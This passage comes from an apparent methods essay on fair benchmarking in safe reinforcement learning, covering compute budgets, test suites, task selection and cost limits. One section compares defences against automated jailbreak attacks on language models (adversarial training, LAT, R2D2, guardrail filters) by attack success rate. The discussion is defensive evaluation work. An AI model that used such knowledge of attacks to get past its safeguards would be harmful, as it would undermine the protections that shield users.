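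Doggo's need for more compute and the failures on it probably have the same cause. Doggo has twelve controls, while Point and Car have two, so it takes longer to learn to move at all, and an agent that can barely walk has little chance of learning to walk around hazards. But harder tasks don't always need more compute. Half of the 18 tasks have a denser layout of hazards, and they take exactly as many steps as the easier half. Dropping the denser tasks would save only 50% of the steps and would raise PPO-Lagrangian's return to 0.354, nearly as much as dropping Doggo does.

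The six-task subset is a better compromise than dropping Doggo, because it covers every robot, every type of task and both densities for 21% of the full suite's steps. Its single Doggo task uses two thirds of the subset's steps. The subset is still easier than the full suite, because Doggo makes up a sixth of the tasks instead of a third, and the denser layouts make up a sixth instead of half. Scores on the two sets therefore aren't comparable. A new method with a return of 0.30 on the subset would seem to beat PPO-Lagrangian's published 0.24 on all 18 tasks, but PPO-Lagrangian's own return on the subset is 0.38.

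A judgement that a task takes too much computing also goes out of date. The whole 2019 experiment, with 18 tasks, five methods and three seeds, takes 10.8 billion steps. Spoor and colleagues used about 23 core-hours for each run of 35 million steps. At that rate the 2019 experiment would take about 7,000 core-hours, an eighth of what their own study used. The true figure would be higher because Doggo's body is slower to simulate than a Point robot, but newer simulators are also much faster. A group that plans to leave out Doggo today should first check how much computing it would need.

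### Adversarial training and guardrails

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) also faced this problem in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They wanted to test adversarial training against automatically generated attacks, but generating one attack could take hours on several GPUs, so they judged it infeasible to train on them. Instead, they mixed harmful prompts written by people into the training data. The automated attacks succeeded 96% of the time against an ordinary model and 95% or 96% of the time against the models trained this way. Jain and colleagues did not find this surprising, because their models had not been trained on the kind of attack used in the test. The experiment leaves open whether training on automated attacks would have worked better than training on the human-written prompts, which gave almost no protection.

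Within a year, other researchers had made the original practical to run. R2D2, a method from 2024, keeps a pool of generated attacks and refreshes it during training instead of generating new ones at every step. It still takes a lot of computation. He et al. ran a version of it alongside LAT, CAT and LAT-ReFT on language models that sort text into two classes. The table shows how often an automated attack succeeded on two of their tasks, judging film reviews and checking passwords in an artificial task called PasswordMatch.

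| Defence | Trillions of operations per training example (8B model) | Reviews, 8B model | Reviews, 1.4B model | PasswordMatch, 1.4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97% | 97% | 92% |
| R2D2 | 3,750 | 58% | 19% | 4% |
| LAT | 167 | 2% | 14% | 88% |
| CAT | 185 | 8% | 19% | not reported |
| LAT-ReFT | 140 | 15% | 33% | 52% |

On the film reviews, leaving out R2D2 would have done little harm. It needed 22 times as much computing as LAT on the larger model and was a far weaker defence. On PasswordMatch, leaving it out would have changed the conclusion, because R2D2 let through only 4% of the attacks. Without it, LAT-ReFT would have looked like the best defence despite letting through half of them, and readers might have concluded that nothing works well on this task. He and colleagues suggest that LAT and related methods work poorly when the attack text is about as long as the prompt,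 as it is in PasswordMatch, whereas R2D2 trains on real attack text.

The factor of 22 also needs careful interpretation because it compares computation per training example. R2D2 uses a lot of computation to generate attacks, and the listed settings imply that it trained on only about 4,000 examples (five rounds of 200 steps, with four examples per step). LAT would have used as much computation in total if it had trained on about 90,000 examples. He and colleagues also chose the number of R2D2 rounds to fit their available computing power, and they say that more rounds might improve it, so stopping early may partly explain its weak result on the larger model.

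Coalson and Hong measured computation by the number of forward and backward passes per update. In a forward pass the model processes text, and in a backward pass the training program calculates how to adjust the parameters. Ordinary training takes one of each per update. Their own defence, which trains a model to keep refusing harmful requests when parts of its refusal mechanism are switched off, takes about two of each, and CAT and LAT take 11. This measure doesn't depend on the hardware, but it leaves out the number of updates, and the new defence goes through its training data ten times. The figure of 11 comes from an earlier paper, and it would be lower for LAT with the eight rounds that He and colleagues used.

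By this count, CAT and LAT were the obvious candidates for exclusion, but Coalson and Hong ran them. Averaged over five models and six kinds of attack, jailbreaks succeeded 1.64% of the time against the new defence. The rate was 3.25% for DeepRefusal, the better of the two baselines that need little compute, and that gap is too wide to be plausibly due to the choice of test prompts. The rate for LAT was 2.08%. Its difference from the new defence narrowly missed statistical significance, and LAT had the lowest average on two of the five models. Without CAT and LAT, the new defence would have had a clear lead in safety, but with LAT included, the case for it rests more on its needing less compute to train and refusing fewer harmless requests.

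They left out the older kind of adversarial training that R2D2 represents. They say it takes a lot of computation and that newer methods match or beat it, but they don't say whether the computation is why they omitted it. The PasswordMatch result is a reason not to rely on that generalisation about newer methods, though it comes from models that classify text and may not carry over to chatbots. They also reduced one of their tests to save computation, using 200 harmful prompts for most models but only 100 for the most demanding attack on their largest model. That attack succeeded zero times against LAT, once against CAT and twice against the new defence, so the ranking depends on a difference of two prompts.

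Guardrails, separate filters that screen prompts before a model answers them, use most of their computing after training, because they have to run on every prompt. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 defences of this general kind. Their memory needs ranged from 91 MB to 26 GB, and one defence, SmoothLLM, added up to ten extra model calls per prompt. The extra computing did not reliably improve safety. A small classifier called DeBERTa caught 91% of attacks from datasets it had not trained on, while SmoothLLM caught 56%. By the published figures, DeBERTa also raised a false alarm on about 3% of harmless prompts, compared with 19% for SmoothLLM.

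Several of the defences were so slow that Zizzo and colleagues limited the test data for all of them to at most 2,000 prompts from each dataset. Going by the dataset sizes they list, this limit affected only harmless prompts, because the largest set of attacks had about 645 test prompts. The number of harmless prompts in their main test fell from about 68,000 to 9,543, while the number of attacks barely changed. Removing harmless prompts raises precision, the share of a filter's alarms that are real attacks, because it removes false alarms. If the filters had raised false alarms at the same rate on the discarded prompts, SmoothLLM's precision would have been about 12% instead of 49%, and DeBERTa's would have been 86% instead of 98%. The cut does not affect the rates at which the filters catch attacks, so those are the safer figures to quote.

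### The case for leaving things out

Requiring every comparison to include every serious method would shut small groups out of the field. One more baseline can take considerable compute even when training it takes none. Coalson and Hong's main comparison covers 30 model versions (five models, each undefended and with five defences), and preparing the test attacks took about 4,200 GPU-hours, or up to 140 per version. One more defence on all five models would have added up to 700 GPU-hours, 13% of the project's total. Those GPU-hours could instead be used for more seeds or better tuning of the baselines that readers care about most.

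There is also a practical argument for leaving out methods that need a lot of computing. Someone with a single graphics card can't use R2D2, so comparing it with LAT-ReFT doesn't help them choose. A filter that needs ten extra model calls per prompt may never be switched on. For such readers, a comparison of the methods they would use is enough. Including an undertrained method can also do more harm than openly leaving it out, since a method given a twentieth of the training it needs will look worse than it is, and later papers will cite the bad number.

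These are good reasons for not running a method, but they don't justify a claim about how safe it is. Readers may weigh compute against safety differently from the researchers. The operator of a chemical plant might accept using 22 times as much compute for a defence that lets through 4% of attacks instead of 52%. Results for a compute-intensive method also show what is achievable, which may give other researchers a reason to look for a way that needs less compute.

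A method that needs too much computation for a comparison may still be practical to use. Researchers have to run it for every task, seed and trial setting, whereas a user trains it once. On the figures above, the complete R2D2 run on the 8-billion-parameter model took about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single modern data-centre chip can do in about a day or less. The practical argument against computationally heavy methods is much stronger for guardrails, which need the extra computation on every prompt.

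Lack of computing power seems a sound reason to omit a method that has already done badly on similar tasks at full strength. It is a weak reason to omit the only method or task of its kind. R2D2 was the only method of its kind among the defences that He and colleagues tested, and the Doggo tasks were the only ones of their kind in Safety Gym.

### Alternatives to silent omission

Plotting each method as a point, with its compute on one axis and its failures on the other, lets readers choose their own compute budget. A method is worth considering if no other method both uses less compute and fails less often. In the results for film reviews on the 8-billion-parameter model, only LAT and LAT-ReFT pass this test. A curve for each method, from runs at several compute budgets, is better still. He and colleagues drew one for their own method by varying how much they cut down the copy of the model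 that prepares the training attacks. Removing a quarter of one part of that copy saved 20% of the operations and raised the attack's success rate from 26% to 33%. Removing half raised it to 89%, a jump that a single point would not have shown. The curve would be more useful if it were plotted alongside curves for the rival methods.

If the full experiment needs too much compute, researchers can run the method on a smaller model, for fewer steps or on fewer tasks. But the comparison may come out differently at a larger scale. On film reviews, R2D2 looked nearly as good as LAT on the 1.4-billion-parameter model, at 19% against 14%, but on the larger model the gap was 58% against 2%. Small runs are most useful when they include two or three model sizes, so that readers can see whether the gap grows. The reduced version may also leave out what makes the method work, as the experiment by Jain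 and colleagues shows.

An equal-compute comparison gives every method the same amount of computing to use in its own way. If one method takes two passes per update and another takes 11, the first gets five and a half times as many updates. This is fairer than equal steps when computing is the scarce resource. It is less fair to methods like R2D2 that need a lot of computing before they start to improve, so researchers should report results at more than one budget. In safe RL they should also report environment steps, because a method that saves computing by taking more real steps may cause more harm while it learns.

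Copying published numbers takes no computing, but the risks are high. Safety Gym scores, for instance, are fractions of what Ray and colleagues' own version of PPO achieved. A team that divides its results by those of a different PPO and compares them with the published 0.24 is using a different scale. The tasks, the cost limit or the attacks may also have changed since publication. Copied numbers should therefore be labelled in the table, and they are safer for showing that a method is roughly competitive than for deciding which of two similar methods is better. Downloading the original trained model is much better, where it has been released. Coalson and Hong did this for their baselines when they could, which saved them from training those models themselves and still let them test every defence in the same way.

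The easiest remedy is to narrow the claim. Instead of "the safest method on Safety Gym", researchers can write "the safest of five methods on the Point and Car tasks; we did not run Doggo, which would have taken 600 million more steps per method and seed". Readers then know what was left out, how many more steps it would have taken and what the claim covers, and a better-funded group can see which experiment to run.

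### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a group working on Safety Gym can afford 3 billion environment steps. That is 300 runs of 10 million steps, and one Doggo run uses up ten of them. Here are three ways to spend the budget:

| Plan | Main comparison | Tuning | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 10 methods × 6 tasks × 5 seeds = 300 | none | none |
| Tuned | 5 methods × 5 tasks × 8 seeds = 200 | 5 methods × 10 trials × 2 tasks = 100 | none |
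| Tuned, with a hard task | 5 methods × 4 tasks × 7 seeds = 140 | 5 methods × 10 trials × 2 tasks = 100 | 2 methods × 1 task × 3 seeds × 10 = 60 |

The broad plan produces the most impressive table, but its results are probably the least reliable, because all ten methods run at default settings and changing a single setting was enough to reverse a ranking in the CRAX experiments. The tuned plan drops five baselines and one task so that each remaining method gets ten tuning trials, run on two tasks that the group keeps out of the final results. It still provides no results for the robot on which constrained methods failed.

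The last plan seems the best use of the budget. Compared with the tuned plan, it drops one easy task and one seed per method, which frees 60 runs' worth of steps for Doggo. That is enough for three seeds each of the new method and its strongest rival on one Doggo task. Three seeds are enough to detect a complete failure but not a small difference, and the settings come from simpler robots, so the group should present the result as a check on whether the new method works on Doggo at all. Running all five methods on that task would take 150 runs' worth of steps, half the budget.

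The same arithmetic applies when a method needs much more compute than the others. If one of the five baselines used five times as much compute per run, its share of the tuned plan (40 final runs and 20 trials) would use up the whole budget of 300 ordinary runs. Running it untuned on two tasks with three seeds would use the equivalent of 30. The group could make room for that by leaving the method out of the main comparison and reducing the runs for the other four. Cutting those four from eight seeds to seven on all five tasks, and from ten tuning trials to eight, would free 36 runs.

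Whichever plan the group chooses, it should decide what to leave out before it sees any results. A team that drops the Doggo robot after one poor score can say that it required too much compute, which is the same reason a team that never tried it can give. Readers can tell the two apart if the plan is dated and estimates the compute needed for each omitted item.

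## Choosing a standard test suite

A test suite is a published set of tasks, often with ready-made baselines and an evaluation procedure. A group that adopts one makes many of the decisions discussed so far all at once, including some it may not notice.

### The problem in 2019

When Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in 2019, papers on safe reinforcement learning used different tasks and evaluation procedures, so readers could not compare the methods or tell which lines of research were promising. Achiam and colleagues judged safety from graphs of cost during training, preferring the method with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit, while other groups counted how often the agent entered an unsafe state. DeepMind's earlier suite, AI Safety Gridworlds, had only one task on avoiding harm while learning, set in a small two-dimensional grid.

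If one paper showed smaller cost spikes on a running robot and another showed fewer collisions in a cluttered room, nobody could say which method was safer without rebuilding one of the experiments. A shared test suite makes that unnecessary if everyone uses it the same way.

### Safety Gym's design and ranking rule

Safety Gym's 18 constrained tasks combine three robots, three jobs and two densities of hazards. The robot has to reach a goal, press the highlighted button among several, or push a box to a goal. Depending on the task, it must avoid danger zones on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Nine other tasks have no hazards, so researchers can check that an agent can learn the job before they add the safety requirement. The layouts are random, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one route.

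The environment returns cost as a separate number instead of subtracting it from the reward, because it is hard to choose a suitable penalty before training. The suite lets experimenters set the cost limit, but 25, the limit Ray and colleagues used in their experiments, became a convention after several later suites adopted it.

Ray and colleagues first rank agents that keep the limit above those that break it. Among agents that keep it and have trained for the same number of steps, one then ranks above another if it does better on either return or cost rate and at least as well on the other.

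The rule leaves two agents unranked if one has the higher return and the other has the lower cost rate. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to Safety Gym, gives results that illustrate the rule on a task in which the Point robot drives to goals. PCPO is a variant of CPO that improves the reward first and then moves the policy back towards the limit.

| Method | Return (PPO = 1) | Final cost as a multiple of the limit |
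|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| PCPO | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| CUP | 0.46 | 0.73 |

CPO has the highest return but ranks last because its cost is 10% over the limit. The other three methods all meet the limit, so having the lowest final cost does not raise CUP's rank. Ranking those three would also require their cost rates.

The sharp cut-off can decide a comparison on a tiny difference in cost. In the main CRAX results from Tomilin and colleagues, FOCOPS had a return of 37.2 and a cost of 25.1 on the simplest navigation task. PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9, so it counts as the winner despite its lower return.

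To compare methods across many tasks, Ray and colleagues average a violation score:

max(0, cost − limit) / (PPO's cost − limit)

If the limit is 25, PPO's cost is 65 and the method's cost is 35, the score is 10/40, or 0.25. A cost of 20 scores zero, the same as a cost of 25, so extra caution on one task cannot offset breaking the limit on another. Ray and colleagues ask for an average of zero "or within noise of zero", and how much noise to allow is a matter of judgement.

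### What the later suites changed

Software problems were one reason researchers built new suites. Safety Gym depends on MuJoCo, a physics simulator that was proprietary at the time, so Gronauer (2022) built the 16 tasks in *Bullet-Safety-Gym* on a free simulator. By the time the report came out, DeepMind had bought MuJoCo and announced that it would open the code, which Gronauer acknowledges removed the original motivation. Ji and colleagues objected to the software that connects Safety Gym to MuJoCo, which had become hard to install and which its developers stopped updating after 2021. Their suite, Safety-Gymnasium, uses MuJoCo directly and installs with one command.

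Other test suites offer more variety. Ji and colleagues thought three robots and three tasks were too few, and the images too crude for testing agents that see through a camera. They evaluated methods on 54 environments, made up of 40 navigation tasks, six tasks in which a robot must run within a speed limit, and eight in which several agents each control part of one body. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) adds drones, robot arms, tasks such as chasing moving targets, and "ghosts", which are hazards that move towards the robot. It combines these into 72 test settings. SafeOR-Gym (2025) covers operations research, the mathematics of planning problems in industry, instead of robotics.

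Shared tasks are of limited use if every group writes its own baselines. Ji and colleagues released SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, alongside their tasks, and checked the code line by line against well-known public versions where these existed. OmniSafe, another 2023 library from the same group, also provides algorithms with default settings. Zhao and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the safety mechanism by building every method in GUARD on the same underlying algorithm, TRPO, with the same network size and training procedure. One of the eight methods they advertise as safe is TRPO itself, which ignores cost.

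SafeRL-Kit changed the definition of safety. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, argue that an average over episodes works badly when the limit is close to zero. With thousands of steps in an episode, it is hard to identify the action that caused a violation, and the agent often either stops improving or breaks the limit anyway. They require instead that, at every state the agent visits,

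expected discounted future cost ≤ 0.1

A violation t steps ahead adds γᵗ to this sum, where γ is the discount factor. With a γ of 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen 229 steps ahead adds about 0.1, so the agent must stay out of any state from which it is bound to commit a violation within about 229 steps.

The table shows what the main experiments in each suite fixed. The counts of methods include unconstrained ones.

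| Suite | Tasks | Methods | How the settings were chosen | Cost limit | Seeds | Main safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | 18 | 5 | by hand | 25 | 3 | excess over the limit; cost rate |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 16 | 5 | separate search on each task | 0.2, 10 or 25 | 4 | final cost ÷ limit |
| SafeRL-Kit | 6 | 6 | same safety threshold on every task | aims for zero cost | 5 | share of unsafe steps, in tests and in training |
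| Safety-Gymnasium | 54 | 16 | not given in the main text | 25 | 3 or more | final cost ÷ limit |
| GUARD | 72 | 8 | common settings shared, others tuned | 0 | not given in the main text | cost and cost rate relative to TRPO |
| CRAX | 24 | 8 | library defaults, with sweeps on three tasks | 25 | 10 | final cost; share of tasks within the limit |

No two rows in the table are the same. The suites have made results comparable among papers that use the same one, but comparing a paper that used GUARD with one that used CRAX is about as hard as it was in 2019.

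### CRAX and the value of speed

Most safe RL suites simulate the robots on CPUs, which become the bottleneck. CRAX runs both the simulation and the learning on a GPU, with thousands of copies of the robot acting at once. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. The navigation and speed-limit tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, and four others are new: walking under a low ceiling, walking with some feet off the ground, stepping between hazards on a path, and moving a robot arm around hazards. Tomilin and colleagues designed the easiest level so that most existing methods could learn something useful, and the hardest to leave room for future methods to improve.

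The CRAX paper compared simulation speed on three tasks that exist in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, using identical hardware. Safety-Gymnasium was faster with only a few copies of the robot, but it levelled off at between 3,000 and 20,000 steps per second and ran out of memory beyond 256 copies. CRAX peaked at about 340,000 steps per second with a humanoid robot and about a million on the other two tasks, which is 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's peak. The paper estimates that a full evaluation takes two weeks on one chip with CRAX and would take close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

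The estimate looks conservative. Eight methods, 24 settings and ten seeds make 1,920 runs of 500 million steps each, or nearly a trillion steps in total. At 20,000 steps per second, the runs would take about a year and a half.

The speed gain for a single experiment is much smaller because CRAX runs are so long. Ray and colleagues trained their simpler robots for 10 million steps, a fiftieth of CRAX's 500 million. At its peak speeds, Safety-Gymnasium would take between 8 and 56 minutes to simulate 10 million steps. A full PPO run on CRAX's robot-arm task takes 13 minutes, and 500 million steps with the humanoid would take about 25. Tomilin and colleagues made the inherited navigation tasks harder because the extra speed allowed longer training. A group with a GPU therefore gets harder tasks and much longer runs in roughly the same time, but a ranking after 500 million steps may not hold after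 10 million.

CRAX's builders acknowledge its limits. The GPU version of MuJoCo does not support some types of collision. All the published tests limit expected cost over an episode, although users can add other constraints. Tomilin and colleagues did not test model-based methods, which learn to predict the effects of an agent's actions, or multi-agent methods.

The hardware also suits some algorithms better than others. Off-policy methods, which store old experience and reuse it, ran at about a third of PPO's speed in CRAX. But Ray and colleagues singled out methods with a memory or a learned model as the most interesting for reducing harm during training, because an agent that learns only from fresh experience has to keep having accidents in order to learn about them. The published comparisons in Bullet-Safety-Gym, SafeRL-Kit, GUARD and CRAX contain no model-based method. A team with a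 method like that of Thomas and colleagues, which learns a model to foresee falls, would have to add a comparable baseline itself.

### What a suite cannot fix

A library's default settings tend to become everyone's baseline, as they did for Wagner and colleagues and for Girstl and colleagues. Gronauer tried nine combinations of settings for each of four constrained methods on each of his 16 tasks, and no combination kept cost under control on every task. He concluded that results from one configuration can mislead, and he recommends searching over a grid of settings for every new comparison. Tomilin and colleagues reply that a fast suite makes such searches practical. It does, but researchers still have to run them and use the findings, and the main CRAX results kept the default clip setting.

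The same algorithm can also give different results in different libraries. Ji and colleagues tested this on several algorithms. On the Point robot's goal task, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.66 and a cost of 0.77 times the limit with OpenAI's original code, but a return of 0.47 and a cost of 1.50 times the limit with SafePO. Under the ranking rule, it passes in the first library and fails in the second, so a new method could beat the SafePO version just by staying within the limit. Ji and colleagues present the comparison as evidence that SafePO performs at least as well as other code, and its average ratio of return to cost over ten tasks is better (0.64 against 0.41 for PPO-Lagrangian). But that ratio can rank a method that breaks the limit above one that keeps to it, and an average over ten tasks is a poor guide to any one of them. A paper should therefore name the library and version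 behind each baseline.

Tasks also differ between suites. Safety-Gymnasium kept Safety Gym's Point and Car robots, but Ji and colleagues adjusted their bodies to stop them from shaking, so scores for Point are not comparable between the two suites. Tomilin and colleagues warn that scores on the navigation tasks in their suite, CRAX, are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium numbers. They also closely matched one Safety-Gymnasium task, in which a four-legged robot must keep to a speed limit, and trained PPO-Lagrangian on both versions. In both, the final return was close to 3,000 and cost hovered around the limit, but training took about 1.0 million steps to reach that return in CRAX and about 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. The two programs differ in how they handle contact and in details of PPO. A method could therefore appear to learn twice as fast as another only because the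 two were tested in different suites.

Details of the evaluation can matter as much as the task. Gronauer gradually reduced the randomness in the robot's actions to zero during training, then tested the trained policy without any. In those tests, CPO met the limit on 13 of his 16 tasks without its failure predictor, so randomness in the actions is another possible explanation for its poor results in Safety Gym.

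Researchers are also more likely to tune their methods to popular tasks. Random layouts do not stop them from adjusting a method until it suits a particular mix of robots and hazards. Ray and colleagues did not set aside layouts for final testing, though they note that their software makes it easy to do so.

Results for one method, USL, show why a second test suite is useful. Zhang and colleagues introduced USL in the same paper as their suite, SafeRL-Kit. The method corrects an unsafe action through small adjustments before the robot carries it out. On a speed-limit task, the agent trained with USL was unsafe on 0.63% of time steps, compared with 27% for a Lagrangian method, and they report that USL outperformed existing methods overall. That advantage did not carry over to GUARD, another suite, where Zhao and colleagues found that USL earned good rewards but learned only mediocre safety.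 They had rebuilt it on TRPO and given it a different training schedule, so the weaker result may be due to these changes rather than the tasks.

### Definitions of safety that drop out

A suite also makes one definition of safety easy to test, and people test the others less. Ray and colleagues define safety through constraints and argue against definitions that other researchers use. They object that requiring an agent to always be able to undo what it has done rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. They also argue that if safety means steady improvement in reward, or little variation in it, a single reward has to describe both the task and the safety requirement.

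A more fundamental criticism is that somebody still has to write the cost function. If the designer forgets a hazard, an agent can stay within its cost limit and still do harm, so constraints may only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that a program can learn costs from human judgements, just as it can learn rewards. They also expect such costs to transfer better between tasks, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. This is plausible, but they call it a conjecture, and their experiments use hand-written costs. Their reply shows that constraints are compatible with work on specification, but a good score on a suite is still not evidence that an agent would be safe where the designer has overlooked something. Ji and colleagues similarly concede that their suite does not cover every form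 of constraint, in particular those that arise when people and machines work together.

### Matching the suite to the claim

The best suite depends on the claim the researchers want to make. Safety-Gymnasium is the natural choice for showing an improvement over existing methods on robot navigation, because Tomilin and colleagues describe it as the most widely used suite for this kind of control, and readers will know the tasks. The researchers should still rerun the baselines themselves. If the claim is that one safety mechanism works better than another, GUARD's shared foundation removes a common source of confusion, although its published comparison includes no version of PPO-Lagrangian.

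A claim that an agent avoids danger at every step needs a test like SafeRL-Kit's, since an average over episodes can't support it. Bullet-Safety-Gym suits methods for robots that train in simulation before they are deployed, because Gronauer judges safety at the end of training and ignores earlier violations. For a robot that learns in the real world, that evaluation would leave out the most important harm, which happens during training. CRAX is the best choice for showing that a result holds across many seeds and settings. It is less useful for agents that rely on camera images, because on five of its eight tasks no method learned anything meaningful from them, even when it ignored safety.

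The robots in a test suite should resemble those the paper makes claims about. In GUARD, Lagrangian methods were the safest on robots with legs or linked bodies, but earned mediocre rewards. On robot arms they struggled to learn the task, while methods that correct each action before it happens did well on both reward and safety. Results from walking robots alone would therefore be a poor basis for choosing a method for a factory arm.

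A custom task is justified when no standard suite contains the danger that a method addresses. Ascari and colleagues, for example, used a simulated city with pedestrians. Girstl and colleagues used mazes to which they could add one room at a time, which showed where exploration fails more clearly than a crowded arena would. Disappointing results on the standard tasks are a much weaker reason to use a custom one. Readers cannot tell whether a team designed a task to expose a problem or to make its method look good.

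A team can answer that suspicion with fairly little work. Safety Gym includes a tool for building new tasks from its robots and hazards, and Ji and colleagues say that a custom environment in Safety-Gymnasium takes about 100 lines of code. A task built this way keeps the familiar robots and the separate cost signal. The team should publish the code, include unconstrained PPO and a well-tuned PPO-Lagrangian, and report at least one standard task, even if the new method has no advantage there.

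## Choosing tasks and cost limits within a suite

Researchers using a test suite must choose which tasks to run and what cost limit to set. Safety-Gymnasium has dozens of tasks and an adjustable cost limit, so a team that tries enough combinations will probably find one that suits its method.

### How much a free choice of tasks can do

Suppose that a new method and an old one are equally good, so that each has an even chance of leading on any task. If the researchers pick four tasks in advance, the new method leads on all four with probability 1/16, or about 6%. Now suppose they run eight tasks and decide afterwards which four to publish. They need only four wins somewhere among the eight. There are 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns of wins and losses, and the number of patterns with exactly four, five, six, seven or eight wins is

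70 + 56 + 28 + 8 + 1 = 163

Suppose a new method is no better than the old one and has an independent 50% chance of leading on each of eight tasks. The probability that it leads on at least four is 163/256, or 64%. Choosing four tasks after seeing the results therefore makes it about ten times as likely that the new method leads on all four as choosing them in advance. A worse method, with a 40% chance of leading on each task, would still lead on at least four 41% of the time.

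Extra baselines make such a sweep harder. If the new method has to beat four equally good rivals, its chance of leading on a task falls to one in five, and its chance of winning at least four of eight tasks falls to about 6%. If the four tasks were fixed in advance, its chance of winning all of them would be 0.16%.

These figures assume that results on different tasks are independent. Real tasks come in families, and a method that does well on one navigation task will often do well on another. The actual probabilities therefore differ from these figures, and a team can also gain an advantage by choosing a whole family of tasks that suits its method.

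None of this requires dishonesty. A team may stop working on a task because its method keeps failing there, and think of that task as a false start by the time it writes the paper. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed that changing the tasks alone could significantly alter how machine learning methods compare. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by ranking 13 forecasting methods on subsets of 13 datasets. When four datasets, a typical number in that field, were chosen to favor a given method, six of the 13 methods could come first and ten could reach the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

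*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a large collection of datasets for classifying time series, gives a more extreme example. It presents a deliberately worthless method that beats a standard baseline on all 20 datasets shown but does much worse on most of the others. It also lists published studies that used only part of the archive without explanation, and points out that readers cannot know whether the choice came before or after the results.

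### Different winners from the same results

Researchers have even more freedom in safe RL, because they also choose how to combine return and cost when deciding which method wins. The CRAX results show how much this freedom matters. In each of the suite's 24 settings, Tomilin and colleagues gave the win to the method with the highest return among those with a cost below 25. The table below separates their results for the three navigation tasks and the robot arm from those for the four tasks in which a robot walks or runs. CRPO improves the reward when cost is within the limit and reduces cost when it isn't.

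| Method | Wins, all 24 | Within limit, all 24 | Wins, navigation and arm | Within limit, navigation and arm | Wins, walking | Within limit, walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 1 | 42% | 7 | 100% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 6 | 67% | 0 | 100% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 3 | 42% | 0 | 75% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 1 | 92% | 1 | 100% |

No method is best overall, but either half of the settings alone would suggest a clear winner. A paper on walking robots would conclude that P3O is the best method and perfectly safe, while a paper on navigation and robot arms would conclude that FOCOPS is the best and that P3O usually breaks the cost limit. Neither paper would look selective, because each would have 12 settings and a sensible theme.

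The result of a direct comparison between two methods depends just as much on which tasks are included. Suppose a method wins a setting if it alone meets the cost limit, or if both methods meet it and it has the higher return. P3O then beats PPO-Lagrangian in 14 settings and loses in nine, and both exceed the limit in the remaining one. But PPO-Lagrangian wins five of the six settings on Push and Circle, where P3O wins none, while P3O wins all six on Pathway and Lift.

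The result also depends on which settings are counted and how strictly the cost limit is applied. In three of the 24 settings, plain PPO meets the limit even though it doesn't constrain cost, so one could argue that they don't test safety. On the hardest level of Lift, where a six-legged robot must walk with four feet off the ground, P3O wins with a return of 0.1 because the other methods within the limit earned 0.0. Leaving out these four settings turns P3O's lead over FOCOPS, eight wins to six, into a tie at six each. If costs up to 10% over the limit are also accepted to allow for noise, FOCOPS leads six to five. Each of these choices is defensible, and a researcher who had already seen the results could pick the ones that make a preferred method win.

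### How the cost limit changes the ranking

The clearest evidence on cost limits comes from two versions of a study by Spoor and colleagues. The first, from 2025, covered four navigation tasks at a cost limit of 25 and found that updating the multiplier automatically did as well as the best fixed multiplier, and sometimes better. The 2026 revision added four tasks in which a robot must run without breaking a speed limit, and tested every task at two cost limits. Across this wider range, no way of setting the multiplier was consistently best.

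The revised experiment had two stages. In the first, the researchers used the runs with 25 fixed multipliers, which ranged from 0.1 to 10, to draw a curve for every task that shows how return and cost change as the penalty grows. In the second stage, they compared three ways of meeting a given limit:

- a fixed multiplier, read off the curve at the point where cost crosses the limit;
- the plain update rule, also called gradient ascent;
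- the PID variant of that rule.

The cost limits were 10 and 25 for the navigation tasks, and 25 and 400 for the speed tasks. All results are averages over the last 5% of training.

On PointPush1, in which the Point robot pushes a box to a goal, only the plain rule of the three stayed within a limit of 10, and only the PID rule stayed within a limit of 25. The winner in a paper that used just one of these limits would therefore depend on which one it used. However, the plain rule exceeded the limit of 25, and the PID rule the limit of 10, each by less than one standard error, so the reversal could disappear with new seeds.

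Judged the same way, the winner also changes between limits of 25 and 400 on three of the four speed tasks. With the two-legged HalfCheetah robot, for example, the better automatic rule had a return of 2,965 at the lower limit, against 2,862 for the fixed multiplier. At the higher limit, the fixed multiplier led by 4,089 to 3,365, but its returns varied by about 2,000 from run to run, so this reversal is uncertain as well. The study gives good reason to doubt any general ranking based on a single limit, though it doesn't establish which method is best at each limit.

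The effect of changing the cost limit depends on the return–cost frontier, which is the highest return an algorithm can achieve at each level of cost. If every policy the algorithm can learn were plotted with cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical, the frontier would be the upper edge of the points. Its slope is the extra return gained by allowing one more unit of cost. A small reduction in the limit therefore lowers return a lot where the frontier is steep and very little where it is flat.

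Take two invented methods. Method A finds policies on the frontier but is cautious, and always ends up 10 units of cost below the limit. Method B uses the whole allowance, but its return is always 2 below the frontier. Compare how far each falls short of the best return the limit permits:

| Slope of the frontier near the limit | A's shortfall | B's shortfall | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 return per unit of cost | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 2 | B |
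| 0.05 return per unit of cost | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | 2 | A |

Being cautious loses a lot of reward where the frontier between reward and cost is steep, but little where it is flat. Changing the cost limit is therefore enough to reverse the ranking, even though both methods are the same in every row.

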